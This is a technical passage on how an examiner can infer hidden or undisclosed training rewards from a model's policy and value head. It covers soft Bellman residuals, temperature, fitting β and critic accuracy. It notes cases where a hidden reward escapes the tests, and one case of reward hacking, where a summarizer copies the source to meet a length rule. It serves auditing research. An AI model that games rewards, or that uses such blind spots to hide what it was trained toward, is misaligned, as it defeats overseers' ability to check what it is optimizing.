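where Q(s,a) is the reward plus γE[V(s')]. If the examiner's belief about the reward is correct, the residual for an action is V(s) + β log π(a|s) − Q(s,a). By the equation above, these residuals average to zero under the policy, however badly it was trained.

If the examiner's belief about the reward is wrong, the average equals the average undisclosed reward at that step. For example, if training includes an undisclosed bonus of 1 for moving right but stops while the policy at S is still 50:50, the average residual at S is 0.5. So with an accurate head, a nonzero average in some state cannot come from poor optimization. The test still works when transitions are random, because a residual computed from one sampled next state is correct on average, as *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) notes for the closely related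 error in Q.

The residuals of individual actions are less reliable. The table shows how three imperfections change them in the two-step task when the examiner knows the true reward and uses β = 1.

| Policy | State | π(better) | Residual, better | Residual, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft optimum | A | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped early | A | 0.731 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| No entropy bonus | A | 0.990 | 0.03 | −2.57 |
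| Same policy at A and B | A | 0.845 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Same policy at A and B | B | 0.845 | 0.11 | −0.59 |

**Stopping early.** In the second row, training stopped when the log-odds of the better action at A had risen from 0 to 1, halfway to the value they would have reached with full training. The implied rewards of the two actions differ by 1 instead of 2, as if the worse action earned extra reward. For a language model, training starts from the reference model, so stopping early shrinks the differences between implied rewards towards zero. The residuals are then negatively correlated with the known reward, which gives an examiner a way to recognize early stopping.

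PPO's clipping has a similar effect, but mainly on actions that started out rare. With the probability ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, PPO stops pushing an action's probability up once it has grown by 20% in one round, though updates for other tokens can still raise it further. At 20% per round, a token needs 35 rounds to go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, but only two to go from 0.4 to 0.5. If training ends too soon, the rewarded tokens that began rarest have the most negative residuals. Clipping does not move the optimum, because the policy no longer changes there and the ratio is 1.

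**No penalty, or a changing penalty.** Without an entropy bonus or divergence penalty, the policy keeps moving towards a single action throughout training. An examiner who assumes β = 1 then overstates the differences between rewards. In the third row, for example, the worse action at A appears to carry a penalty of 2.57.

If the developers lower β during training and the policy lags behind, its log-ratios still reflect the older, higher β. Multiplying them by the final β makes the implied differences too small, and raising β during training has the opposite effect. Replacing the reference model partway through can also distort the result, even if each stage converges. In a one-step problem, the first stage multiplies each action's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization, and a second stage that starts from the new reference multiplies it by the same factor again. Compared with the original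 reference, the policy looks as though it had been trained on twice the reward.

**Limited capacity.** A small network may not be able to treat every state separately. The last two rows of the table describe a network that must use the same policy at A and B. The ideal log-odds of the better action are 2 at A and 1 at B. The network's best compromise is 1.70, which is closer to A's value because it visits A 70% of the time. As a result, differences between rewards look too small at A and too large at B. This is harder to recognize than early stopping, because someone who examined only B would see what seems to be a hidden preference for the better action.

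A state that comes up once in 100,000 runs contributes little to training. The policy there may stay near its starting point, which shrinks the implied differences, or it may copy behaviour from similar common states, which can raise or lower the residual. Rare actions are a problem even in common states because the formula uses logarithms. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the implied reward by 0.69β, while raising it from 0.500 to 0.501 increases it by only 0.002β.

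### Separating preferences from planning

In these cases, the examiner knew the reward and could work out what the training had done wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows neither. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy perfectly and tries to infer the reward and planner that produced it.

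Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner always connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Watching the person in more environments does not solve the problem, since the planner can account for the behaviour there too.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this favours the wrong answers. Three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any that fit:

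- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

A short program can build each of them from the policy. The same method can reverse any sensible explanation. If a person's behavior can be explained by saying that they are good at getting what they want, it can be explained almost as simply by saying that the person wants the opposite and fails to get it just as consistently.

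The result depends on a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could give the right pair the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument rests on how irregular human biases are and how much people disagree about what counts as rational. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply.

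Soft optimality with a positive β is an assumption of this kind. If we change the sign of both β and the reward, every Q-value changes sign, but Q/β and the policy stay the same. In the two-step task, a system that seeks the reward of 2 therefore behaves like one with β = −1 that is trying to avoid it. An accurate value head would distinguish the two training rewards, since it would give A a value of 2.127 under the first and −2.127 under the second. Someone examining an AI system also has the training code, which an observer of humans lacks. But the code describes how training changed the network, and as Turner argues, the finished network may choose its actions in some other way.

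### Which modelling errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an observer infers a reward while assuming the wrong planner. They call two rewards equivalent if both give the same ranking of policies. For an observer who assumes soft optimality, they prove that a wrong β is the only mistake about the planner that leaves the inferred ranking correct for every true reward.

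One such mistake is to confuse a soft optimizer with a Boltzmann-rational system, whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/β) with the ordinary Q, which leaves out future entropy. Suppose one door leads to a state with a single action that gives a reward of 2, and another leads to a state with ten actions that give no reward. With β = 1, a soft optimizer chooses the second door more often, because the soft value of the state behind it is log 10 = 2.30. A Boltzmann-rational system chooses the first door about 7 times as often as the second. An observer who took that system for a soft optimizer would wrongly infer a bonus of 2.30 for choosing the first door.

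The Boltzmann-rational model is more tolerant of error. If the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one, the model works for any system that gives every action a nonzero probability and the best actions the highest probability.

A wrong discount factor is harmful under either model. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.99 when the true value is 0.98. Adding 99 to the reward for entering some state and subtracting 100 from every reward for leaving it is potential shaping at γ = 0.99, so the old and new rewards are equivalent under the observer's model. But at γ = 0.98, the later loss is discounted to 98, so entering the state is worth 1 more than before. Scaling up both changes makes this difference as large as we like. A wrong model of where actions lead causes the same kind of problem.

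A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far misspecification can move the inferred reward from the true one. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards order policies identically, 1 means that they order them oppositely, and 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. Any error in the discount factor or the transitions, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

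Small errors in the observed policy can be worse, producing distances close to 1. If the better action at A had a reward of 0.01, the system would choose it with probability 0.5025, and if the reward were −0.01, with probability 0.4975. The preferences are opposite, but an observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell them apart. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without changing the policy.

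These theorems describe the worst case for an observer who sees only the policy. The errors are much smaller if the observer also has a value function. If the observer then uses γ̃ instead of the true γ, the implied reward is wrong by (γ − γ̃)E[V(s')]. Using 0.99 instead of 1 in the two-step task adds only 0.021 to the reward for moving left and 0.013 to the reward for moving right. An error in a probability changes the implied reward by β times the error in its logarithm. Small mistakes therefore cause small errors in reward, except for rare actions, though they can still reverse the order of two nearly equal policies. Skalse and Abate also mention restricting the possible rewards to exclude the harmful cases, but this works only if the true reward is not excluded too.

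### Small residuals with wrong values

So far the value function has been accurate. It is tempting to take a small residual as evidence that it is, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this inference is unsafe. They study the ordinary value of a fixed policy, where the Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If Δ is the error in a value estimate, then

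Bellman error = Δ now − γ × (average Δ at the next step)

Value errors in the same direction mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If the errors are +1 or −1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1, although the values are no further from the truth. An estimate that is too high by 100 everywhere also has a Bellman error of 1. An average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

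The same cancellation affects the soft residual. Suppose a value head overstates the values of S, A and B by 50 each in the two-step task. The residuals for the first moves are still zero, and the error appears only at the final actions, where the next value is known to be zero. If the examiner's data leave out those actions, every measured residual is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the data lack a step that the policy might take later.

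Fujimoto and colleagues found the same mismatch in standard benchmark tasks. They trained value functions on a million steps generated by the policy under study, using three methods. One minimized the Bellman error directly, one repeatedly fitted the values to targets computed from an earlier copy of the network, and one fitted them to observed returns. Direct minimization had the lowest Bellman error and fitting to returns had the highest, but direct minimization had larger value errors than repeated fitting, and that gap grew when the data came from a different policy. An examiner therefore can't use the size of the Bellman error to decide which of two value heads to trust.

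Tasks with a known end allow a partial guarantee about the error in the values. *CC-AOS* (2026) studies optimal stopping, where a system decides at each step whether to stop or continue. It proves that if the final values are exact, the error in an earlier value is at most the sum of the largest residuals at the steps after it. The argument also applies to the soft Bellman equation, because a log-sum-exp never enlarges the biggest difference between two sets of Q-values. But for an answer of 1,000 tokens with residuals of up to 0.01, the bound is 10, which may exceed the whole reward. The guarantee also requires the largest residual over all possible states, while an examiner measures only a sample. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the residual was a poor guide to performance unless the sample matched the states that the optimal policy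 visits.

If the examiner sees only part of the state, even unlimited data may not determine the true residual. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) cites a result from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which shows that environments can produce the same observations and rewards but different Bellman errors. This problem could arise for a robot with limited sensors. A language model that only writes text avoids it as long as the examiner has the complete text.

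## What changing the temperature can and cannot reveal

Comparing a policy with a value head "at several temperatures" can mean changing the β in the implied-reward formula, changing the temperature T at which a finished model generates its output, or comparing models trained at different values of β. Only separate training runs provide new data about the reward, and even those data do not fully determine it.

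### Changing the β in the formula

Suppose the developers trained at β and the examiner calculates with β′. The probabilities and values stay the same, so the implied reward shifts by

(β′ − β) log π(a|s)

In the two-step task, using β′ = 2 instead of the true β = 1 gives an inferred reward of −0.367 for moving left and −1.181 for moving right, although the true reward for both is 0. At A, the inferred reward is 1.873 instead of 2 for the better action and −2.127 instead of 0 for the worse one. A β that is too high makes every action look penalized, especially rare ones, while a β that is too low makes rare actions look as if they earned a bonus. With a reference model, the inferred reward shifts by (β′ − β) log(π/π_ref), so a β that is too high adds reward to tokens that training made more likely and subtracts it from those it made less likely.

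The shift averaged over the policy's actions is −(β′ − β) times the policy's entropy in that state, or −0.617 at S. If the value head is accurate, a wrong β can produce a nonzero average residual, but poor optimization cannot. The examiner can recognize a wrong β because the average residual it produces is larger in magnitude in states where the policy has higher entropy.

The policy alone does not determine β. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) prove in *TRAIL-IRL* that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number multiplies the soft values by that number and leaves the policy unchanged. Final rewards of 4 and 2 at β = 2 therefore produce the same behaviour as final rewards of 2 and 1 at β = 1. The goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues does not depend on the scale of the utility for the same reason. In a task with n states, the policy leaves the n state values and β undetermined,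 a total of n + 1 numbers.

Zhu and colleagues fix the reward and β by convention. They shape each reward so that it averages zero over the actions in every state, then rescale it to a size of 1. Under these two rules, a policy that is not completely random corresponds to exactly one reward and one β. They used the method to sort 140 autumn migration tracks from 79 white storks by what the birds seemed to prefer and how consistently they acted on it. The best model had four rewards and three temperatures: 0.544, 0.801 and 1.048. These temperatures have no absolute meaning, because a different rule for the size of a reward would change them.

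In the same work, Zhu and colleagues simulated data with several true temperatures and compared their model with one that had the same number of groups but wrongly assumed a single β. The single-β model recovered the rewards less accurately and predicted new tracks less well, because it could fit differences in randomness only as differences in preference.

### Fitting β to a value head

A value head in known reward units rules out the doubling, since doubled rewards would double the values. But it does not determine β by itself. For any β, the implied-reward formula still finds a reward that fits the policy and the values. Steps with a known reward of zero are not enough either, because zero stays zero when the reward and β are both doubled. Together, the two are sufficient. Setting the implied reward to zero gives

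β = (γE[V(s′)] − V(s)) / log π(a|s)

In the two-step task, β is (2.127 − 2.494)/(−0.367) = 1 for the left move and (1.313 − 2.494)/(−1.181) = 1 for the right move. We can calculate β from one step and use every further step to check it.

Now suppose training included the hidden bonus of 1 for moving right, while the examiner believes that both first moves pay nothing. The left move still gives β = 1, but the right move gives 2.65, so the examiner can tell that something is wrong. A least-squares fit to both moves gives β = 1.61, with residuals of −0.48 for left and 0.63 for right, whereas the true bonuses are 0 and 1. The fitted β accounts for part of the bonus, and the rest is spread over the residuals of both actions.

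In general, if h is the hidden reward at each step, the fitted value is

β − Σ h log π / Σ (log π)²

with the sums running over the steps in the fit. A bonus on a few tokens among thousands of ordinary ones hardly changes the result and stays visible in the residuals. A hidden reward that rises and falls with log π disappears into the fitted β.

If the hidden reward h is exactly c log π, with c smaller than β, fitting β leaves no residuals. Training maximizes the reward minus β log π, so adding c log π to the reward has the same effect as lowering β to β − c. In the two-step task, suppose β = 1 and the hidden reward is 0.5 log π, where π is the policy that training ends with. The policy and soft values are then exactly those of a system trained at β = 0.5 without a hidden reward. The hidden reward for moving right is −1.02, but an examiner who fits β gets 0.5 and finds no residuals. The only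 clue is that the developers' documents say β = 1, so an examiner should compare the fitted value with the documented one before using it.

Rewards of roughly this kind exist. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, cite work that trains language models on their own confidence, with no outside measure of whether an answer is right. They prove that if the only reward for a response is its log-probability under the reference model, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This sharpens the reference model's probabilities. At β = 1, for example, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Accuracy can improve as well, because the gain in the true reward depends on how strongly that reward varies with the model's confidence, so better answers do not show that training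 rewarded correctness.

An examiner who knows the rewards can also estimate β from averages. If the head accurately predicts the soft value of the current policy, then in every state

β = (V(s) − E[r + γV(s′)]) / H(s)

where the expectation is over the policy's own actions and H(s) is its entropy. This holds even if training stopped early. In the earlier case of early stopping, the better action at A had log-odds of 1 instead of 2. Comparing those log-odds with the rewards of 2 and 0 suggests β = 2, while the averages still give the true β of 1. A difference between the two estimates means that the policy is not the soft optimum for those rewards. If the head predicts plain value, the numerator is zero and so is the estimate.

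### Sampling a finished model at another temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so the probabilities at T = 1 determine those at every other T. Sampling at ten temperatures therefore adds no information to the comparison with the value head.

Changing the temperature can, however, create false residuals. At T = 0.5, the two-step policy moves left with probability 0.836. Putting this probability into the formula with β = 1 and the original values gives a reward of 0.19 for moving left and −0.63 for moving right. Neither reward exists. They appear because the value head describes the policy that training produced, and the examiner has compared it with the policy at T = 0.5.

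Sampling at a lower T also does not show what training at a lower β would have produced. A system trained at β = 0.5 moves left with probability 0.869, compared with 0.836 for the original system sampled at T = 0.5. The difference comes from the entropy included in V(A) and V(B). Halving β lowers these values from 2.127 and 1.313 to 2.009 and 1.063. V(B) falls more because B's two actions are closer in reward, so more of its value came from entropy.

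Tomihari and Sato derive the exact size of this gap for text. In a deterministic task with an entropy bonus, halving β squares the probability of each whole path and then rescales once. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares each step's probabilities and rescales at every step. The odds of one token over another under the two procedures differ by a factor that depends on how predictable the rest of the text is after each token, as measured by Rényi entropy. For a power of 2, the factor is the chance that two independent continuations of the first token are identical, divided by the same chance for the second. These chances are 0.790 after moving left and 0.607 after moving right, so the factor is 1.30, which raises the odds from 5.09 under sampling to 6.63 under retraining. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the gap vanishes only if the product of the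 rescaling factors along a sequence is the same for every sequence, which is rarely true of a language model.

Low-temperature sampling and squaring the weights of whole sequences can favour different first tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the belief that the two procedures are the same "a common misconception" and gives an example with two tokens, a and b. The sequence ab has weight 0.40, while ba and bb have 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole sequences gives 0.160 for starting with a and 0.125 for starting with b, which favours a. Low-temperature sampling adds the weights for each first token before squaring, which gives 0.160 and 0.250 and favours b. In this example, an examiner who used a low T to predict a model retrained at half the β would predict the wrong first token more often than not.

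With a reference model, the equivalence fails even for a single choice. Suppose the reference model gives token X a probability of 0.9 and token Y a probability of 0.1, and Y earns a reward of log 9. Training at β = 1 makes the two tokens equally likely, and sampling from that policy at T = 0.5 keeps them equally likely. Training at β = 0.5 instead gives Y a probability of 0.9. The results differ because the sampling temperature sharpens the whole policy, including the part inherited from the reference model, while β scales only the change that training made.

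Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this fact to imitate other values of β without retraining. They prove that the optimal policy at β/λ is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ

for whole responses y. Since nobody can sum over all possible responses, their method applies the same mixture one token at a time, by adding λ times the trained model's logits to 1 − λ times the reference model's. This is only an approximation, for the reason that separates 0.836 from 0.869.

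Varying T or λ can still make rare behaviour easier to find. If there are only two possible tokens and one has probability 0.001 at T = 1, raising T to 2 makes that token about 31 times as likely. A higher λ exaggerates whatever training rewarded. Liu and colleagues applied their method to a model trained to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding anything. The model invented less at λ = 2 than near λ = 0, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and lapsed into nonsense. The copying suggests what the reward model favoured. A large λ also multiplies the errors in the two models' log-probabilities, which may explain the nonsense.

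### Training at two temperatures on the same reward

A second training run at another β does produce new data. Suppose developers train two systems on the same reward in the same environment, one at β₁ and one at β₂. The theorem of Cao and colleagues applies to each run separately, so there are two implied-reward equations. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

β₂ log π₂(a|s) − β₁ log π₁(a|s) = D(s) − γE[D(s′)]

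where D = V₁ − V₂. The two value functions appear only through their difference. Any function of the state can be added to both without changing the equation, and by potential shaping each such addition corresponds to a different reward. The reward is therefore as undetermined as it was with one policy.

Cao and colleagues' theorem about two agents avoids this when the discount factors or transitions differ enough, because the two value functions then enter the equations differently. With equal discount factors and transitions, the two halves of the matrix in Rolland and colleagues' test are identical, so its rank is at most n, while identification requires 2n − 1. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more general condition: two environments cannot identify a reward if potential shaping in each can produce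 the same new reward. When only β differs, any potential produces the same new reward in both environments.

Retraining at a different β cannot distinguish the two systems with undocumented rewards, one for moving right and one at B, because they behave identically at every β. At β = 0.5, for example, each moves right with probability 0.527. Retraining with a discount factor of 0.5 did distinguish them.

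Two values of β do allow a test of whether both systems optimized the same reward. The first policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, which does not affect the optimal policy at any β. So if the reward is the same, the first policy, together with β₁ and β₂, predicts every probability in the second.

The test is convenient to run with the rules of Zhu and colleagues. If the rewards for the actions in each state average zero, a policy determines the reward divided by β. At A, log-odds of 2 give 1 for the better action and −1 for the worse one, and at B the numbers are 0.5 and −0.5. The soft values of A and B, also divided by β, are log(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 1.127 and log(e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.813. At S the policy favours left by 0.814 in log-odds. The difference between the soft values accounts for 0.314 of this, and the remaining 0.5 becomes 0.25 for left and −0.25 for right. The table compares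 the results for four policies and lists one action per state, since the other has the same number with the opposite sign.

| Action | Trained at β = 1 | Trained at β = 0.5 | Trained at β = 1, sampled at T = 0.5 | Trained at β = 0.5 with a bonus of 1 for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L at S | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.50 |
| Better at A | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Better at B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

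If two systems share a reward, each number in one column is β₁/β₂ times the corresponding number in the other. The system trained at β = 0.5 passes this test, with a factor of 2 in every row. The hidden bonus breaks the pattern at S, and so does sampling at T = 0.5, so a colder copy of the same model cannot replace a second training run.

A wrong belief about β is easier to detect here than a wrong discount factor, which Yao and colleagues showed can lead to a unique but false reward. The examiner can read β₁/β₂ off the table instead of assuming it. But doubling all the rewards in the second run would look the same as halving its β, so the test still does not reveal the scale of the reward.

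For a language model with one reward per response, the test becomes a straight line. The log-ratios of different responses to the same prompt should satisfy

log(π₂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = (β₁/β₂) log(π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

Plotting one log-ratio against the other requires neither a value head nor knowledge of the reward. Responses that lie off the line are those for which the two runs imply different rewards. The responses have to be complete, because if they are cut off partway, every possible next text has its own unknown D, and these unknowns can account for any difference between the models. A partial record may be enough in environments where different actions can lead to the same state, because those actions then share one value of D.

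Ordinary training errors also move points off the line, and stopping one run early can change the line's slope. Two runs at the same β show how much scatter to expect, since their points should lie on a line with slope 1.

A pass means only that the runs agree. The prediction would still hold if both included the same hidden bonus, so the test cannot expose a flaw in a reward model that both runs used. It is useful when one run may have acquired something that the other lacks, for example through tampering or an accident of training.

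### Adding the two value heads

The two policies together determine D, so they can also be used to check the value heads without using the reward. In the two-step task with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, D must be 0.414 at S, 0.118 at A and 0.250 at B. If the heads differ by other amounts, at least one is wrong or predicts something other than soft value. The check misses any error that both heads share, because it cancels in the difference. If both overstate B by 1, for example, the heads still pass, but both implied rewards are wrong.

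Whether a head's prediction rises or falls with β can show which kind of value it predicts. The soft value includes β times entropy, so it rises with β at a rate equal to the expected future entropy. At A, it rises from 2.009 at β = 0.5 to 2.127 at β = 1, while the plain value falls from 1.964 to 1.762 because the policy becomes more random and collects less reward.

Language models trained with a reference model lack this clear signal, because a higher β lowers both the soft value and the plain value. With a 50:50 reference policy, the soft value at A falls by 0.229 and the plain value by 0.202. Heads would need to be accurate to about a hundredth of the reward at stake to distinguish the two.

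### Experiments with several values of β

Liu and colleagues compared their approximation with models retrained at each β, so their experiments roughly test the straight-line relation. In the simplest experiment, a small model learned to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. A summary received a reward of 0 if its length was in that range and −1 otherwise. The retrained models and the approximations had similar rewards and length distributions.

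In a second experiment, the researchers trained a larger model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and used it to imitate models trained at β values from 0.2 down to 0.01. A language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitations and the retrained models had similar win rates, even when β was a tenth of the original.

This is some evidence that trained language models respond to β roughly as soft optimizers would. But lengths and win rates are averages, so a hidden reward that affected one response in a thousand would barely change them, though it could stand out in a plot of individual log-ratios.

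*DeRaDiff* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for image generation. It trains the model SDXL at six values of β between 500 and 10,000, uses one trained model at a time to imitate the others, and scores images for 500 prompts on three automatic measures. The two-temperature test requires a set of models like this, trained on the same objective and differing only in β, but the published comparison again uses average scores.

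The length experiment also shows why agreement across values of β does not rule out reward hacking. A model can satisfy the length rule by copying the source text and cutting it off after 45 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the overall quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose. Every model was trained on the same reward, so ideal versions of them would pass the two-temperature test even as the summaries grew worse. Lowering β made the flaw easier to see, but researchers needed a separate measure of quality to recognize it as a flaw.

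## What trained value heads estimate and where they part from the policy

The implied-reward formula requires the policy's soft value in each state. A trained value head may predict a different quantity, or predict the right one too coarsely to be useful. Its predictions may also stop matching what the policy does in unfamiliar situations.

### Plain value in place of soft value

PPO fits its value head to the returns of its training runs. If those returns contain only rewards, the head learns plain value, which leaves out future entropy. In the two-step task, the plain values are 1.762 at A, 0.731 at B and 1.445 at S. Putting these into the formula gives a reward of −1.181 + 1.445 − 0.731 = −0.467 for moving right and −0.683 for moving left, although the actual reward for both moves is zero.

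To correct the error, let F(s) be the expected future entropy from s onwards, including the entropy of the choice at s:

F(s) = H(s) + γE[F(s')]

The expectation is over the policy's own actions and the states they lead to. If U is the plain value, the soft value is V = U + βF. Using U in place of V therefore changes the implied reward for action a by

−β (F(s) − γE[F(s') | a])

| State | Plain value | Expected future entropy | Soft value |
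|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.445 | 1.049 | 2.494 |
| A | 1.762 | 0.365 | 2.127 |
| B | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |

For moving right, the error is −(1.049 − 0.582) = −0.467. Moving left looks worse than moving right by 0.217 because there is less future entropy at A than at B. An examiner could mistake this for a hidden bonus for moving right.

The residual averages −βH(s) over the policy's actions, or −0.617 at S. Correct soft values with β = 2 instead of 1 give the same average, so distinguishing a plain value head from a wrong β requires the residuals for individual actions. The wrong β makes moving right look worse than moving left.

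An examiner can correct a plain value head by adding βF. The examiner can estimate F without knowing the rewards, by sampling continuations from each state and adding up the policy's entropy along them. With a reference model, the soft value is instead the plain value minus β times the expected future divergence, so the errors tend to have the opposite sign. With the 50:50 reference policy, a plain value head gives false rewards of 0.010 for moving left and 0.227 for moving right.

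### Where the penalty enters training

The kind of value a value head learns depends on where the developers put the entropy bonus or divergence penalty. PPO's usual entropy bonus is a separate term in the policy's loss and isn't included in the returns, so the head learns plain value.

This placement also changes the policy. The loss rewards the entropy of the present choice, but the advantage, which carries all information about the future, counts only rewards. If training converges, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the plain value of taking that action. In the two-step task, the odds of moving left become exp(1.762 − 0.731), so π(L) is 0.737 instead of the soft optimum's 0.693. The plain value is then the right one to use, with a correction for the present choice only:

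r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + βH(s) + U(s) − γE[U(s')]

The equation is exact for this policy, and both first moves get an implied reward of 0. Kang and colleagues derive the version with a reference model. They chose plain value because it avoids estimating future divergence when computing advantages. The same equation would leave errors of −0.067 for left and 0.150 for right if applied to the true soft optimum. An examiner therefore has to check the training code to find out which equation applies.

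Developers who train language models on human preferences often subtract the penalty from the reward at every token. The reward that the head learns from is then

r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

The expected sum of these penalized rewards is the soft value of the current policy, so a head that fits this sum accurately needs no correction. Putting the head's values into the implied-reward formula gives the reward before the penalty, so comparing the result with the penalized reward would count the penalty twice.

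Many recent training runs for mathematical reasoning use a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty in the reward. The plain value of an unfinished answer is then its probability of ending up correct. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the model finish the answer many times, and use the estimate to measure the accuracy of value heads.

### Heads that predict the average for the prompt

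Chen, Dong and colleagues made this measurement in *Hista and Numca* (2026) with a benchmark called SVEB. They are a different group from those behind LC-ERD and the loop-free method. They cut a model's answers off at random points, had the model complete each fragment 20 times, and used the average reward as the reference value. A method's score is the average absolute difference between its estimates and these reference values.

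Chen and colleagues kept the policy fixed while training the critic, so the critic's target did not change. Their simplest test used about 1,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 unfinished answers and the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. They compared the critic with the group average, which gives every unfinished answer the average reward of 40 complete answers to the same prompt. The group average had an error of 0.164, while the critic had an error of 0.161 on unseen data and 0.152 on its training data. Most of the critic's predictions were very close to the group average, and the same pattern appeared in science, general questions and programming. The critic had learned roughly how hard each problem was for the model, but little about whether a particular answer was going well.

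The errors were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model. The critic in this table had trained on the data used to test it.

| Field | Group average | PPO critic | Average of two sampled completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many numbers | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.188 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.139 |
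| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.113 |

The critic improved on the group average by 8% to 10%, so the collapse was not complete, though some of this gain may come from memorization. In every field, finishing the answer twice and averaging the rewards gave a better estimate than the critic. With 20 completions, the reference values are noisy enough that even a perfect estimate could have an average error of up to about 0.09.

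PPO's λ parameter can make the collapse worse. It determines how much of the head's training target comes from the final reward and how much from the head's own later predictions. With λ = 0.95, the final reward makes up only about 0.6% of the target 100 tokens before the end, while with λ = 1 it is the entire target. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, errors were lower with λ = 1, but the predictions still clustered around the group average.

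### What a flat head does to the residual

If a value head gives every unfinished answer the value of its prompt, V(s) and V(s') cancel at each token before the last. The implied reward at those tokens is then β log(π/π_ref), whatever reward was used in training.

The table shows this for the two-step task with the 50:50 reference policy. The flat head returns 1.108, the correct soft value of S, for S, A and B.

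| State | Action | True reward | Implied reward with a flat head |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | L, to A | 0 | 0.33 |
| S | R, to B | 0 | −0.49 |
| A | better | 2 | 1.67 |
| A | worse | 0 | −0.33 |
| B | better | 1 | 1.49 |
| B | worse | 0 | 0.49 |

The implied rewards along each path still add up to the correct total, but the flat head cannot show where the reward arrived. If training had included the hidden bonus of 1 for moving right, an accurate head would reveal the whole bonus at that step, while a flat head would give an implied reward of 0.09. The flat head would give the same 0.09 for the system that gets the extra reward at B. The value head was meant to help the examiner distinguish these systems, but a flat one adds nothing to what the examiner could learn from the policy alone.

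### Whether critics follow the course of an answer

A value head with large errors could still be useful if its predictions rose and fell with the true value, since the residual depends on the change in value from one state to the next. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *TPPO* (2026), using a PPO run with Qwen3-8B-Base. They took eight answers to each of 64 prompts and estimated the true value at nine points in each answer from 128 completions per point. They checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the true value between neighbouring points.

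It did so 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, where guessing would give 50%. In one answer, the model wrote the false claim "The only solution is x=0", and its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Noise in the estimated changes could push such a score towards 50%. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, the critic reached only 51.2% even after Wang and colleagues removed the noisiest comparisons. The score gives small and large changes equal weight, so a critic that identified a few decisive mistakes could still score close to chance.

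*TPPO* proposes a different design for the head. By Bayes' rule, each token changes the log-odds of success by

log( P(token | success) / P(token | failure) )

where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. The new head outputs one number per token and adds these numbers up to get the log-odds of success, instead of predicting each value afresh. With the policy fixed and the same loss function, this raised the directional score from 50.7% to 52.7%. Using the new head in training raised average mathematics scores by 8.4 percentage points for the same model. A head can thus be good enough to improve training and still be close to useless for locating a reward.

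*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in preliminary experiments. The critic's value did not fall at the step containing the error. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that led to it. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting whether the final answer will be correct, not whether the current step is. That cannot fully explain the failure, because a fatal error also lowers the chance of a correct final answer, as the fall of 0.992 shows.

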